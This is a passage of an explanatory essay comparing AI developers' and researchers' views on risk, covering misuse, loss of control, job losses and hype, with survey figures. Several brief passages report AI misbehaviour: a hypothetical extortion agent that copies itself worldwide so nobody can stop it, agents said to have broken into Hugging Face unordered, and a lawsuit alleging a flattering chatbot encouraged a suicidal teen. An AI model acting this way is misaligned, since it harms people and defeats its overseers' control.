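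| Loss of consensus reality | Personalised falsehoods that leave people without shared facts | 21.6% | Outside the top five |
| Dangerous capabilities | Abilities that could cause mass harm through misuse, misalignment or failure | 21.6% | 3.49 |

Most of these risks involve people using AI against other people, which fits the view that misuse is the greater danger. But almost three-quarters of the panel left the leading concern, weapons and cyberattacks, out of their top three. If everyone had picked three of the 24 risks at random, each risk would have been chosen by 12.5% of the panel on average, so the leading concern was chosen only about twice as often as chance would predict. Power centralisation also fits the view less clearly, because its definition includes the unfair distribution of benefits, and some of the experts who chose it may have been thinking about inequality.

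In the severity ranking, competition between developers tied for first place and false information came fifth, although neither was among the top five concerns. But only 0.05 points separated first place from fifth, and only experts who claimed expertise in a risk rated its severity. Of the 272 experts, 84 claimed expertise in weapons and cyberattacks, and 80 in power centralisation.

Experts could also consider more than the amount of harm when choosing their top concerns. One expert left out likely risks that institutions would probably fix, such as data leaks, and chose overreliance on AI because it would be hard to reverse. This may help explain why overreliance ranked much higher as a concern than on severity. Competition between developers ranked lower as a concern than on severity, perhaps because experts who feared its consequences chose those instead.

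The severity ratings also allow a more direct comparison with loss of control. Without new safeguards, experts gave weapons and cyberattacks a 21% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030, compared with about 17% for AI that pursues goals in conflict with people's. With practical, affordable safeguards, the figures fell to 12% and 9%. Experts rated misuse as more likely to cause catastrophe in both cases, but the 95% confidence interval for the 21% estimate runs from 15.1% to 27.5%, so the difference may be due to which experts took part.

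Misuse also met the definition of "catastrophic" more easily, since more than $100 billion in losses was enough. One expert argued that cyberattacks involving AI already cost well over $20 billion a year, so total losses would pass that threshold within five years even if nobody died. A person could therefore consider catastrophic cyberattacks more likely than loss of control and still think that losing control of AI would be far worse.

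AI researchers had also rated several kinds of misuse as very concerning in late 2023, when 1,345 of the 2,778 people surveyed by Grace and colleagues judged the eleven scenarios. The shares who answered "substantial" or "extreme" were highest for these:

| Scenario | Substantial or extreme concern |
|---|---|
| Spread of false information, such as deepfakes | 86% |
| Manipulation of large-scale public opinion | 79% |
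| Dangerous groups making powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 73% |
| Authoritarian rulers controlling their populations | 73% |
| Worsening economic inequality | 71% |

These respondents have written AI papers, so they are closer to the people who build AI than the Delphi panel is. Their top four scenarios mainly involve people using AI against other people. But respondents didn't have to choose between scenarios, so the high percentages don't show that they would have ranked misuse first.

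Answers to another question in the same survey give some support to the idea that people are the more likely source of harm. About 650 respondents judged how likely at least some leading AI systems in 2043 were to have each of eleven traits. They rated "take actions to attain power" least likely, and it was the only trait that the median respondent gave less than an even chance. But 82.3% expected systems to find unexpected ways to achieve goals, and a system that does this can cause serious harm without seeking power.

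### The dispute over blame

A company that calls a harm "misuse" can blame the user for something its own design made possible. Critics can cite a lawsuit in which the family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025, alleges that ChatGPT encouraged him. In its November response, OpenAI listed "misuse" and "unintended use" of ChatGPT among the possible causes of his death, as quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine’s ChatGPT Rule Violations*.

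OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused the teenager's death. It said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described having had suicidal thoughts years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The company also argued that he had deliberately got around its safety filters. The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* reports that the family accuses OpenAI of releasing the model despite concerns about its safety and its tendency to flatter users. Both claims could be true, since a user can break the rules of a product that its maker should have designed more safely.

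Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes a lawsuit against OpenAI by a woman who alleges that a stalker used ChatGPT to write false clinical-style reports about her and sent them to her family, colleagues and clients. She argues that the model let him produce convincing documents at a volume and speed that he could not otherwise have managed.

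One Delphi panellist defended holding users responsible by comparing AI to a knife. If the law blamed manufacturers for stabbings, they would eventually make only blunt knives, and a determined attacker would pick up a club. The panellist was writing about discrimination by AI systems, but the argument applies at least as well to deliberate attacks. But a knife maker has no control over a knife after selling it, while a company that runs a model on its own servers can refuse requests and close accounts. OpenAI said it had suspended accounts in the stalking case. The comparison fits developers who publish their models for anyone to download, because they give up most of that control.

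Saeri and colleagues report that, for nearly all of the 24 risks, the median expert on the panel considered developers of general-purpose AI "highly" or "primarily" responsible, and users moderately responsible at most. One expert compared AI companies to social media platforms, where individuals share false information but the platform is the best place to intervene. Another said the businesses that deploy AI have the main responsibility for cyberattacks, since they run the networks and respond to incidents.

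These ratings don't establish who deserves blame, because the researchers asked for a single responsibility score that combined ability to address a risk, duty to do so and contribution to the harm. An expert could give developers a high score just because they are the ones able to act. Few panellists came from frontier companies, so the ratings also mainly show how other people judge developers.

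The objection is stronger against a company's legal defence than against developers who fear misuse. The Google and OpenAI employees who signed the military letters, for example, were asking their own employers to prevent misuse. It would also help to use more precise terms, as O'Donovan and colleagues do when they distinguish malicious use from misuse.

### When a harmful goal meets an uncontrollable agent

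Suppose a criminal tells an AI agent to extort money from hospitals and to keep itself running whatever happens. The agent copies itself to computers around the world. When the police arrest the criminal, the agent keeps going, and even the criminal cannot stop it. This case is both misuse, because a person chose the goal, and loss of control, because nobody can stop the agent. The agent is also aligned in a sense, since it is still doing what its user asked.

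The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did what a criminal might have ordered, but nobody had ordered it. Saeri and colleagues tried to sort such cases by asking whether the harm requires a person to use AI as a weapon. If it does, they put it under weapons and cyberattacks rather than dangerous capabilities, though they accept that AI help with making a biological weapon could belong in both.

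Some precautions reduce the risk of both misuse and loss of control. When a lab tests how well its model can hack, monitors what its agents do and protects the model from theft, it makes it harder for criminals or a misaligned system to cause harm. Other precautions reduce one risk but increase the other. Training a model to always obey makes it easier to control but also more useful to a terrorist, and a model can only refuse bad orders if it has some capacity to overrule its user. Labs could keep their most capable models from the public, but that would leave those models in the hands of the companies and governments that some developers fear most.

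## The view that lost jobs and wages are the nearest danger

AI could also do great harm without escaping control and without anyone misusing it. Suppose a company buys a system that does its accountants' work well, and then employs fewer accountants. Developers who call such job losses the nearest danger need not think they are the worst one. The losses could arrive first because they require only that AI keeps improving and employers keep buying it.

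In *Is Silicon Valley building a permanent underclass?*, the journalist Jasmine Sun (2026) found this fear throughout the AI industry in San Francisco, among engineers and investors with very different politics. Most people she knows there think "the median person is screwed". Amodei has made the best-known public prediction, that half of entry-level white-collar jobs may disappear by 2030.

### How AI could take jobs and bargaining power

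Labs already measure their models against paid work. OpenAI's GDPVal test covers 44 occupations, from estate agents to news analysts. Tejal Patwardhan, who leads OpenAI's evaluations of its most advanced models, told Sun that no model equalled human experts when the company released the test. Within months, OpenAI reported a win rate of more than 80% against professionals. That doesn't mean AI could take over 80% of jobs, because such tests consist of narrow tasks and leave out much of what makes a real job complicated, as Sun points out in *notes on AI, labor, and China*.

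Many developers expect young people to suffer first. Sun gives the example of a design firm where a senior designer creates a brand's visual style and a junior one draws illustrations in that style. An image generator helps the senior designer try out ideas but can replace the junior one entirely, because the editors can request the illustrations themselves. Something similar happens in research. Peter McCrory, an economist at Anthropic, told Fortune (2026) that he gives Claude increasingly sophisticated tasks that he might once have given to a research assistant.

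Junior staff who do find work may also learn less from it. Sun describes an Anthropic experiment in which junior engineers who relied on AI to write code didn't finish much faster and did worse on a quiz about their own work afterwards. If this is typical, firms could eventually run short of the experienced people AI currently helps most.

The wider fear is that workers will lose bargaining power. Workers can demand better pay because employers need them, and if AI does the work, more of the income goes to whoever owns the AI. Amodei told Axios in 2025 that democracy depends on ordinary people having economic leverage. In his January 2026 essay, he warned that AI might create an unemployed or very badly paid "underclass", which would grow as the technology overtook more people's abilities.

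In Silicon Valley, the extreme version of this view is the "permanent underclass". According to this theory, people have only a few years left to build wealth before AI and robots do all the work. After that, nobody would be able to rise by working, and everyone would stay in the class they are in at that point. Yash Kadadi, a 23-year-old start-up founder, told Sun that his peers see this as their "last chance to be a part of the innovation".

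### What researchers told Jasmine Sun

Sun spent two and a half months on the essay and interviewed more than 50 technical researchers, economists and policy specialists. She also held hour-long, off-the-record conversations with researchers at frontier labs, some of them friends and others strangers. She asked them what advice they would give a normal 17-year-old who gets B grades, has no special talent for programming and doesn't think much about AI.

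Sun told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that interviewed her in June 2026, that almost all of them had no idea. They called it a scary time and didn't expect many jobs to be left for such a person. Libertarians and leftists gave much the same answer. She says the vast majority of people she knows in the industry expect mass job losses within a few years, though they disagree about whether people will have work in the long run.

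She is more careful about the permanent underclass, which she describes as in many ways "an edgy joke" that most people don't believe literally. But she knows young workers who took jobs at AI labs because they feared ending up in it. One friend, a doctoral student at Berkeley, told her that about half of the students in her cohort had decided to graduate early and join labs. The labs' very high salaries could explain much of this even if the students had no such fear.

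A researcher who had worked at two frontier labs told Sun that some colleagues worry about job losses because they care about the people affected, while others fear that unemployment would lead to revolution, which would be "bad for business".

Sun noticed that her industry sources were much gloomier about jobs in private and "suddenly became optimists" when she started recording. Public statements may therefore understate this fear, at least among the people she met.

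But her reporting can't show how common the fear is among developers. She doesn't say how many researchers answered the question about the 17-year-old, she already knew some of them, and readers can't check what they said. In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, only 7.1% of researchers named jobs as their main worry, though they were asked to name just one. A researcher who answers "I have no idea" is also partly admitting uncertainty, and may not have a firm forecast.

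Lab researchers know a lot about AI but not necessarily about other people's work. Sun notes that most of them have only ever worked in software, and that most jobs are much harder to automate. Their fears may also depend partly on where they work. On a trip to China in 2026, Sun met teams from nearly all the important AI labs there, and the researchers spoke eagerly about building their own replacements. She suggests several reasons for the difference, including cheaper labour and a government more willing to protect jobs, but warns that censorship distorts what people in China say about AI's effects.

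### Developers' fears for their own jobs

The most detailed evidence about lab employees' own prospects comes from *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, December 2025). In August 2025, the company surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 of them, and analysed 200,000 records of work with Claude Code, its AI programming tool.

On average, the staff said they used Claude in 59% of their work and were 50% more productive as a result. They estimated that a year earlier they had used it in 28% of their work, for a gain of 20%. Such estimates can be badly wrong. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had found that experienced programmers overestimated how much AI helped them with code they knew well. A more objective measure, the number of code changes each engineer completed per day, rose by 67% after Anthropic adopted Claude Code, though more changes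 don't necessarily mean more valuable work.

The staff were not yet close to handing over their jobs. More than half said they could fully delegate no more than a fifth of their work to Claude, and they usually kept design and strategic decisions for themselves. They also estimated that 27% of their work with Claude, such as small tools and extra experiments, would not have been done otherwise. Using AI for this extra work doesn't directly replace anyone.

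Several people worried about losing their skills. One used to read through documentation to solve a problem and learned how the whole system worked along the way, but Claude now goes straight to the answer. Anthropic calls this a "paradox of supervision" because engineers need programming skill to check Claude's work, but relying on Claude may erode that skill. One employee was less concerned about their own career than about whether they could still use AI safely, which connects the fear about jobs to the fear about control.

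Others disagreed. One engineer admitted to getting worse at programming but no longer needed those skills. Another rejected the idea of "getting rusty" because it assumes that programming will someday return to how it was. Some occasionally worked without Claude to stay in practice.

Claude also changed how colleagues learned from each other. One employee now took 80–90% of their questions to Claude first. A senior engineer was sad that junior colleagues asked for help less often, but accepted that they got better answers and learned faster. About half of the staff reported no change in how their teams worked together. Fortune (2026) reported in June that some tech employees found working with AI lonely, and that leaders at Anthropic said the company had adapted to such problems.

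Many interviewees found it hard to say what their jobs would be in a few years. One felt optimistic in the short term but expected AI eventually to "make me and many others irrelevant". Another described their daily work as a way "to put myself out of a job". Some expected to specialise further or to manage large numbers of AI agents. One was very optimistic about the profession as a whole but feared for junior programmers.

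Anthropic doesn't report how many of the 53 interviewees held each of these views, so the interviews show what kinds of fear exist at the company but not which is most common. The company recruited 68 of the 132 people through posts on internal message channels and the other 64 by writing to 207 selected employees, then interviewed the first 53 who responded. People with strong feelings about Claude were probably more likely to take part. The answers weren't anonymous (the first item on Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* was the respondent's name), so employees may have hesitated to criticise their employer's main product. If they did, the study understates their worries.

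Other labs have published less about how their staff feel. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) measures how employees use Codex, the company's AI agent, not what they think of it. Until August 2025, Codex accounted for less than 10% of the text the average employee generated with OpenAI's tools, but by June 2026 it accounted for more than 85%. More than a quarter of what business staff did with Codex was engineering or coding. This could worry engineers, whose skills are worth less if a colleague in finance can do the same work without them. The Next Web points out that nobody outside the company has verified the figures, and that OpenAI doesn't say whether it pushed employees to use Codex.

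METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including 87 software engineers and 71 researchers. It asked how much more value they created with AI, because speed alone can mislead when people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. Like OpenAI's study, the survey is mainly evidence about how useful AI is at work, and only indirect evidence about whether workers fear for their jobs.

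The labs' plans for their own junior staff are more revealing. In early 2026 Anthropic had to judge whether its model Opus 4.6 could easily automate the jobs of its entry-level researchers, and concluded that it could not. METR found that this judgement rested mainly on an internal survey of 16 employees, because most of the company's tests were already too easy for the model. Later that year Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, told The Information that he would choose the company's GPT-5.6 model over a human research intern for most tasks. The Information expected OpenAI to offer few internships to people. In September OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of building an automated research intern.

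Senior staff may not be safe either. Sun quotes Amodei, who wrote that it may be possible to pay employees "long after they are no longer providing economic value in the traditional sense" and that Anthropic was considering several options for its own workforce. Anthropic is growing fast and its employees own part of it, so most would lose their jobs on far better terms than a customer service worker.

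### The calmer experts in Pew's survey

A much larger survey, *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), had different results. Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, compared the views of 1,013 AI experts with those of 5,410 American adults. It questioned the public in August 2024 and the experts between August and October, then interviewed 30 of the experts for about half an hour each.

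To count as an expert, a person had to have presented or published at one of 21 AI conferences in 2023 or 2024, live in the United States, and confirm that their work or research related to AI. The conferences included leading research meetings, business events, and conferences on ethics and government, so some of the experts study or sell AI without building it. Two-thirds of the experts worked at universities and 21% at private companies, and 40% were students. The researchers identified 8,377 people and got answers from 12% of them, even after offering a $25 gift card.

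| View | AI experts | US public |
|---|---|---|
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
| More concerned than excited | 15% | 51% |
| Equally excited and concerned | 38% | 38% |
| AI will lead to fewer US jobs over 20 years | 39% | 64% |
| AI will lead to more US jobs over 20 years | 19% | 5% |
| AI will have a positive effect on how people do their jobs | 73% | 23% |
| AI will have a positive effect on the economy | 69% | 21% |
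| Extremely or very concerned about AI eliminating jobs | 25% | 56% |
| AI is more likely to benefit than harm them personally | 76% | 24% |

The experts did expect AI to cut jobs in some occupations. Seventy-three per cent of both experts and the public foresaw fewer jobs for cashiers, and about 60% of both foresaw fewer for journalists. Experts were much more likely than the public to foresee fewer jobs for truck drivers (62% against 33%) and lawyers (38% against 23%). Yet a third of experts thought AI would make little difference to the total number of jobs, which suggests that many expected new jobs to replace those lost. One interviewed expert disagreed, estimating that AI might create ten jobs for every thousand it destroyed.

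Job losses also ranked low among the experts' worries. Seventy per cent were extremely or very concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI, nearly three times the share who were as concerned about job losses. The experts still worried about AI in general, since 56% feared that the US government would regulate it too little.

The experts' own circumstances may explain part of their calm. Eighty-six per cent had postgraduate education, and most expected to benefit from AI themselves. One told interviewers they were excited about automating code even though this was "in competition with my job". Among people who had used a chatbot, 61% of experts but only 33% of the public called it extremely or very helpful. The experts may have known more about what AI could do, or just been less exposed to its harms, and the survey can't separate these explanations.

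Pew's experts may have been less gloomy than Sun's lab researchers partly because Pew began its survey in August 2024, before agents could work alone for hours. Anthropic's staff recalled using Claude in only 28% of their work that month, and some of Pew's experts might answer differently now. The makeup of the sample may also explain some of the difference. Frontier-lab staff can have been only a small part of it, and Pew doesn't report their answers separately. Working in business doesn't by itself seem to make experts more fearful, however, because 54% of those at private companies were more excited than concerned, compared with 45% of those at universities.

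Pew also asked about the economy as a whole, while Sun's sources talked about the typical person. In a hypothetical economy of ten households, nine earn $50,000 a year and one earns $550,000, for a total of $1 million. If AI cut the income of the nine to $40,000 and raised that of the tenth to $840,000, the economy would grow by 20%, but the median household would lose 20% of its income. An expert who expected this could tell Pew that AI would be good for the economy and tell Sun that the median person would be worse off.

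### What has happened to jobs so far

Labour figures from late 2026 show no mass unemployment, although hiring is weak. HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (December 2026) puts US unemployment at 4.0%. Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). The bank also estimates that data centres have raised construction employment 319,000 jobs above trend. The count of layoffs may be too high, because executives can blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. Zoë Hitzig, an economist formerly at OpenAI, told Sun that when some chief executives say they are cutting jobs because of AI, others feel they must do the same. But the count also leaves out jobs that companies never advertised, and Sun reports falling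 employment among young workers in occupations exposed to AI, such as software engineering and customer service.

Surveys of workers have likewise found little disruption. The researcher behind one survey wrote in Fortune (August 2026) that AI was not having widespread effects on the US labour market. AI's clearest effect on the surveyed workers' opportunities was to help some of them get promoted. The researcher added that it was too early to know whether this advantage would last, partly because newer AI agents can automate more of a job.

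Many economists doubt that AI will cause lasting mass unemployment, because cheaper production has usually increased demand. David George of the technology venture capital firm a16z has used this argument against the idea of a permanent underclass. If AI doubles what each programmer can produce, companies will need just as many programmers when customers want twice as much software, and 50% more when they want three times as much. Sun replies that demand can grow without creating jobs if AI can produce the extra software by itself.

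Other economists expect people to move into work where customers value having a human, such as teaching, nursing and personal care. Jack Clark of Anthropic hopes for this too, and told Sun that AI should make it possible to employ many more of these workers and pay them far more. Sun doubts that this will happen without government action. When her therapist's rate doubled, Sun stopped going and talked to Claude more. If many displaced office workers compete for care jobs, wages in those jobs could also fall.

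OpenAI's *The AI jobs transition framework* makes a narrower case for doubt, arguing that measures of how exposed an occupation is to AI are not forecasts of job losses. Even when AI can do many of the tasks in a job, employers may redesign or expand the job before they automate it. OpenAI benefits if people believe this, but the distinction is sound. In Sun's example, the same image generator threatened one designer and helped the other, although both worked in the same occupation.

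People who fear rapid job losses often compare AI to the "China shock", the loss of American factory jobs to Chinese imports. Bharat Ramamurti, a former White House economic official, told Sun that the shock took several years but AI could have a similar effect in two. The economist Adam Ozimek and two colleagues (2026) argue in *AI labor-market fears through the China Shock lens* that the comparison may give less reason for fear, depending on which features of the China shock also apply to AI.

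The long-run outlook for jobs depends largely on whether people will still do some work better than machines. David Autor of MIT expects new industries to keep appearing that are hard to foresee now, just as earlier generations could not have imagined flight attendants. Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia who also works with Anthropic, thinks no job would be safe once AI outperformed people at everything. They disagree less about the next few years, since even most optimists accept that the transition will be painful for some workers. Carl Benedikt Frey, an economist at Oxford, warns that what economists call the short run can last the rest of a worker's life.

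## The view that extinction warnings distract from everyday harms

Many developers and scholars think AI does most of its damage through the way companies sell it, organisations deploy it and people trust it. Suppose a hospital buys a program that predicts which patients will need extra care. The supplier exaggerated its accuracy, its developers built it using records from a very different set of patients, and busy doctors trust its scores. Some patients then miss treatment they need, even though nobody lost control of a machine, meant any harm or lost a job.

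Some of them also think extinction warnings make such damage harder to prevent. In September 2026, President Trump proposed at the United Nations that frontier AI be renamed "super intelligence". In *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, Sinha (2026) objected that the words people use for AI can misdirect public concern and derail law and policy. Sinha argued that utopian promises about AI and fear of rogue machines both have this problem because they rely on misleading metaphors.

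Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi make a similar complaint in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026). They trace the debate about superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, to the science fiction of the 1990s, and call its survival "a scandal". Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, rejects even the name of the field. John McCarthy coined it in a grant proposal for a 1956 summer project, and Bender argues it was a marketing term from the start. The term now covers chess programs, chatbots and tools that predict protein shapes, which makes them sound like one technology that can do everything.

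It is hard to establish whether warnings about extinction distract people from everyday harms. The claim assumes that attention is limited, and that a minister who spends the morning on rogue AI has less time for faulty hospital software. But some remedies, such as testing systems before release, would help with both. Developers can also consider everyday harms more urgent without thinking that the warnings do damage.

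### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the best-known theory behind this view in April 2025, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed society enormously but stayed under human control. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, turning them into products, adopting those products, and reorganising work around them. A lab might invent a method for reading X-rays this year, but hospitals would still have to buy the software, retrain staff and settle who is liable for mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI to transform society over decades, which would give people many chances to correct problems. They expect harms like those of earlier technologies, such as inequality, and think drastic measures against superintelligence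 would make these worse. They prefer resilience, which means preparing society to absorb and recover from many kinds of harm.

They have since become more cautious about one part of the argument. In September 2025, they wrote in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, that their reasoning would hold even if AI began to improve itself, because many of the limits on its power lie outside the technology. In July 2026, Narayanan told a machine learning conference in Seoul that the framework was correct "unless and until" some break with the past occurred, for instance through self-improvement (Narayanan, 2026, *What will be left for us to work on?*). This concession matters because many lab employees fear self-improving AI most. Narayanan took the possibility seriously but was not "particularly losing sleep over it".

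In November 2026 the two men and a colleague announced a research organisation, STABL, which will measure progress towards self-improvement, among other things. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly but think people and organisations will limit how fast society changes. In their first tests, AI agents could not carry out open-ended research, and expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers.

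The most prominent reply is the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It disputes the claim that advanced AI would spread slowly, and objects to calling a risk "speculative" and then giving it low priority. Both sides can cite evidence about speed. OpenAI's staff came to rely on the company's own agent within a year, but AI companies face unusually few obstacles to using AI. Narayanan and Kapoor give air traffic control as an example of slow adoption, since it still depends on mid-20th-century technology even though the drawbacks of not replacing it are obvious.

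### What AI researchers told University College London

The survey by O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) is the best evidence that many researchers worry mainly about ordinary harms. It ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024. Few of the authors the team invited took part. Most of the 4,260 respondents worked in universities, and 81 per cent were men. They worked in 92 countries, with a quarter based in the United States. The team offered the survey only in English and did not pay respondents.

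The table shows some of the answers to "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

| Worry | What it covers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Intentional harm by criminals or members of the public | 10.6% |
| Misuse | Incorrect or inappropriate use | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | False or misleading content | 8.8% |
| Jobs | AI replacing workers | 7.1% |
| Public understanding | Non-experts misunderstanding what AI is | 5.4% |
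| Hype | Exaggerated claims about AI | 5.1% |
| Bias | Unfair results from AI systems | 4.5% |
| Alignment and control | AI that doesn't follow human values or stay under human control | 4.0% |
| Power concentration | A few companies or people controlling AI | 3.9% |
| Existential risk | Advanced AI causing irreversible catastrophe | 3.4% |
| Nothing | No worry at all | 1.4% |

Nearly a quarter of the answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use. One respondent was "not worried about super intelligent gone-rogue AI itself", but about how armies, criminals and greedy companies would use much less intelligent systems. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as what Narayanan and Kapoor call a normal technology, and recommend that policymakers work on harms that already concern the public instead of speculating about future ones.

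The low figure for existential risk depends partly on how finely the team divided the answers. Responsible AI UK acknowledges that this 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story". The team had separate categories for alignment and control, for advanced AI (2.0%), for unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and for people losing their agency or purpose (1.0%). Adding these to existential risk gives 12.0%, slightly more than malicious use. The true total is probably lower, because the team could put one answer in several categories and some of these answers had little to do with losing control. Even 12% is only about half the share who worried about how people use AI.

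"Malicious use" is also not always an everyday harm. The category includes both researchers who fear that terrorists will engineer a pandemic and those who fear email scams. Few researchers put rogue AI first, but because few respondents gave details, the survey doesn't show how many put some kind of catastrophe first.

### Who worried about what

Respondents' worries varied more with their opinions about AGI than with where they worked. When asked whether AGI was inevitable, with no date given, 51% agreed, 24% disagreed and the rest did neither.

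| Worry | Group that named it more often | Group that named it less often |
|---|---|---|
| Existential risk or alignment | People who think AGI is inevitable, 5% | People who don't, 1% |
| Hype | People who don't think AGI is inevitable, 10% | People who do, 2% |
| Privacy | People who think AGI is inevitable, 5% | People who don't, 2% |
| Hype | Researchers in companies, 7% | Other researchers, 4% |
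| Jobs | Researchers in companies, 9% | Other researchers, 7% |
| Environmental damage | Researchers in universities, 2% | Researchers in companies, 0% |
| Bias | Women, 8% | Men, 4% |

The opposite results for hype and existential risk make sense, because someone who doubts that AGI is coming will see warnings about it as one more exaggeration, while someone who expects it has more reason to fear it. But even among people who thought AGI was inevitable, only one in 20 put existential risk or alignment first. Believing in AGI did not generally make people cautious, since those who thought it was inevitable were also more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible.

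Company researchers worried more about hype than university researchers did, even though companies do most of the advertising, perhaps because they see more closely how sales claims differ from what a product can do. They were also more likely to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks. Worry about existential risk was no more common in industry than in universities, according to Responsible AI UK, but "industry" here includes far more than the frontier labs.

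Women were twice as likely as men to name bias, which affects some groups more than others. They were also more likely to say it was important for regulators to consider AI's effects on different groups, although almost everyone agreed with this. Only 18% of respondents were women, so the overall figure for bias mostly reflects men's answers. If half the respondents had been women, and men and women had each named bias at the same rates as before, the overall figure would have been about 6% instead of 4.5%, and bias would have ranked above hype.

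### Agreement with the British public

O'Donovan and colleagues took some of their questions from 2023 surveys of the British public. When people chose possible negative effects of AI from a list, researchers and the public had the same top three: disinformation, use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime. Among researchers, 77% chose disinformation, 65% data use without consent and 59% cybercrime, according to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society*. Researchers' next most common choice was less social interaction (47%), while the public's was worse customer service.

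Researchers and the public disagreed much more about the benefits. Eighty-seven per cent of researchers thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks (54%) or were about equal to them (33%), compared with 57% of the public. Nine per cent of researchers thought the risks were greater, compared with 28% of the public. Thirty-six per cent of the public did not think AI could have a positive effect on people's lives, a view that fewer than 1% of researchers shared.

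The comparison is rough because it sets researchers around the world in 2024 against British people in 2023. The team found no substantial differences between researchers in Britain and the rest. Researchers may also understand a word like "disinformation" more technically than other people do.

Two-thirds of the researchers surveyed agreed that people who create AI systems should be held responsible for their real-world effects. Many also objected to what companies do before anyone uses a product. Only a quarter thought AI companies should be free to train models on any publicly available text or images, and a majority thought the technology industry had too much influence over research priorities.

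Researchers were less willing to share decisions about AI with the public. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), a longer report on the same survey, notes that researchers tended to attribute public attitudes to a lack of knowledge, and that they wanted the public involved more in how society uses AI than in how researchers develop it. Members of the public who fear for their personal data may care about both the use and the development of AI.

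### Hype as a harm

Hype can do harm by persuading people to buy systems that don't work, trust them too much or spend money on AI when it would do more good elsewhere. One UCL respondent compared AI to a washing machine, saying most people should understand it in general terms without thinking of it as a miracle or an evil. Another feared "poorly thought out policy making resulting from hype and misconceptions". That worry comes closest to the claim that extinction warnings distract from everyday harms, though the respondent could equally have meant exaggerated promises.

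The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a report on the future of AI research in March 2025. Its president, Francesca Rossi, led a panel of 24 experienced researchers who covered 17 topics, and the society also surveyed the wider research community. The survey received 475 responses, 67% from people based mainly in academia and 19% from corporate researchers (AAAI, 2025). About a fifth of respondents were students, and 53% were in North America, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*.

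Most of them thought that people had the wrong idea of AI; Mezha's *Researchers warn* puts the share at 79%. The roboticist Rodney Brooks chaired the chapter on this subject. According to Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI*, the chapter cited an estimate by the consultancy Gartner that hype about generative AI had just passed its peak in November 2024. Panel members discussed the subject again in a video, *AAAI presidential panel*, which AIhub published in January 2026.

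O'Donovan and colleagues also cite AAAI's findings that 76% of respondents thought scaling up existing approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI, and that 77% prioritised designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over pursuing AGI directly.

The 76% figure reflects opinion in late 2024 or early 2025, and AI has improved a great deal since then. AI now does part of Anthropic's research with little supervision, and Narayanan, a longstanding critic of exaggerated claims, said in July 2026 that AI was advancing very rapidly in software engineering and in AI research itself. This progress counts against the respondents' doubts but doesn't quite settle the question they answered, because developers have done more than scale up what they had in 2024. For example, they have trained models to reason through a problem before answering. The respondents also had no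 agreed test for when AGI has arrived.

Hype can persist even when AI is progressing rapidly. A supplier can exaggerate what an excellent model will do in a particular hospital. On the other hand, someone who last tried a chatbot in 2024 may now underestimate AI.

### Harms that product developers see

Most of the researchers in these surveys don't sell products to customers such as hospitals or banks. In *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied people who build software on models that someone else has trained. They interviewed 18 developers for about an hour each, surveyed 86 more, and compared their concerns with 874 cases in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near-harms from AI. They recruited 13 of the interviewees by contacting 667 Hugging Face users and the other five from their own contacts.

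| Concern | Interviewees who raised it (of 18) | Share of incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, biased or inappropriate output | 13 | 32.4% |
| Unreliable models | 8 | 50.3% |
| Leaks of private data | 8 | 2% |
| Irresponsible or unintended use | 6 | 30.9% |
| Malicious use | 5 | 27.7% |

One developer described people using software for medical purposes it was not certified for. The incidents included self-driving cars that ran red lights and companies that let software choose whom to lay off without anyone checking. In 15.1% of incidents, an unreliable system and irresponsible use were both to blame.

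Irresponsible use received the lowest importance score of any concern in the survey, although it played a part in nearly a third of incidents. Gao and colleagues take this as a sign that developers pay too little attention to it. However, the incident database probably misses many harms that are hard for users to see. Users can see a car run a red light, but they rarely learn that a model was trained on private records.

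Developers often relied on others to make their products safe. Eight interviewees trusted the companies that supplied their models to have followed safe practices. One described disclaimers as a way to avoid responsibility when something goes wrong. Another left sensitive decisions to the legal and compliance teams and said, "if they say no, I just stop". Developers also complained that they had little guidance. One pointed out that there was no measure of whether a model was safe enough, and 79% of those surveyed agreed that unclear safety policies made their work harder.

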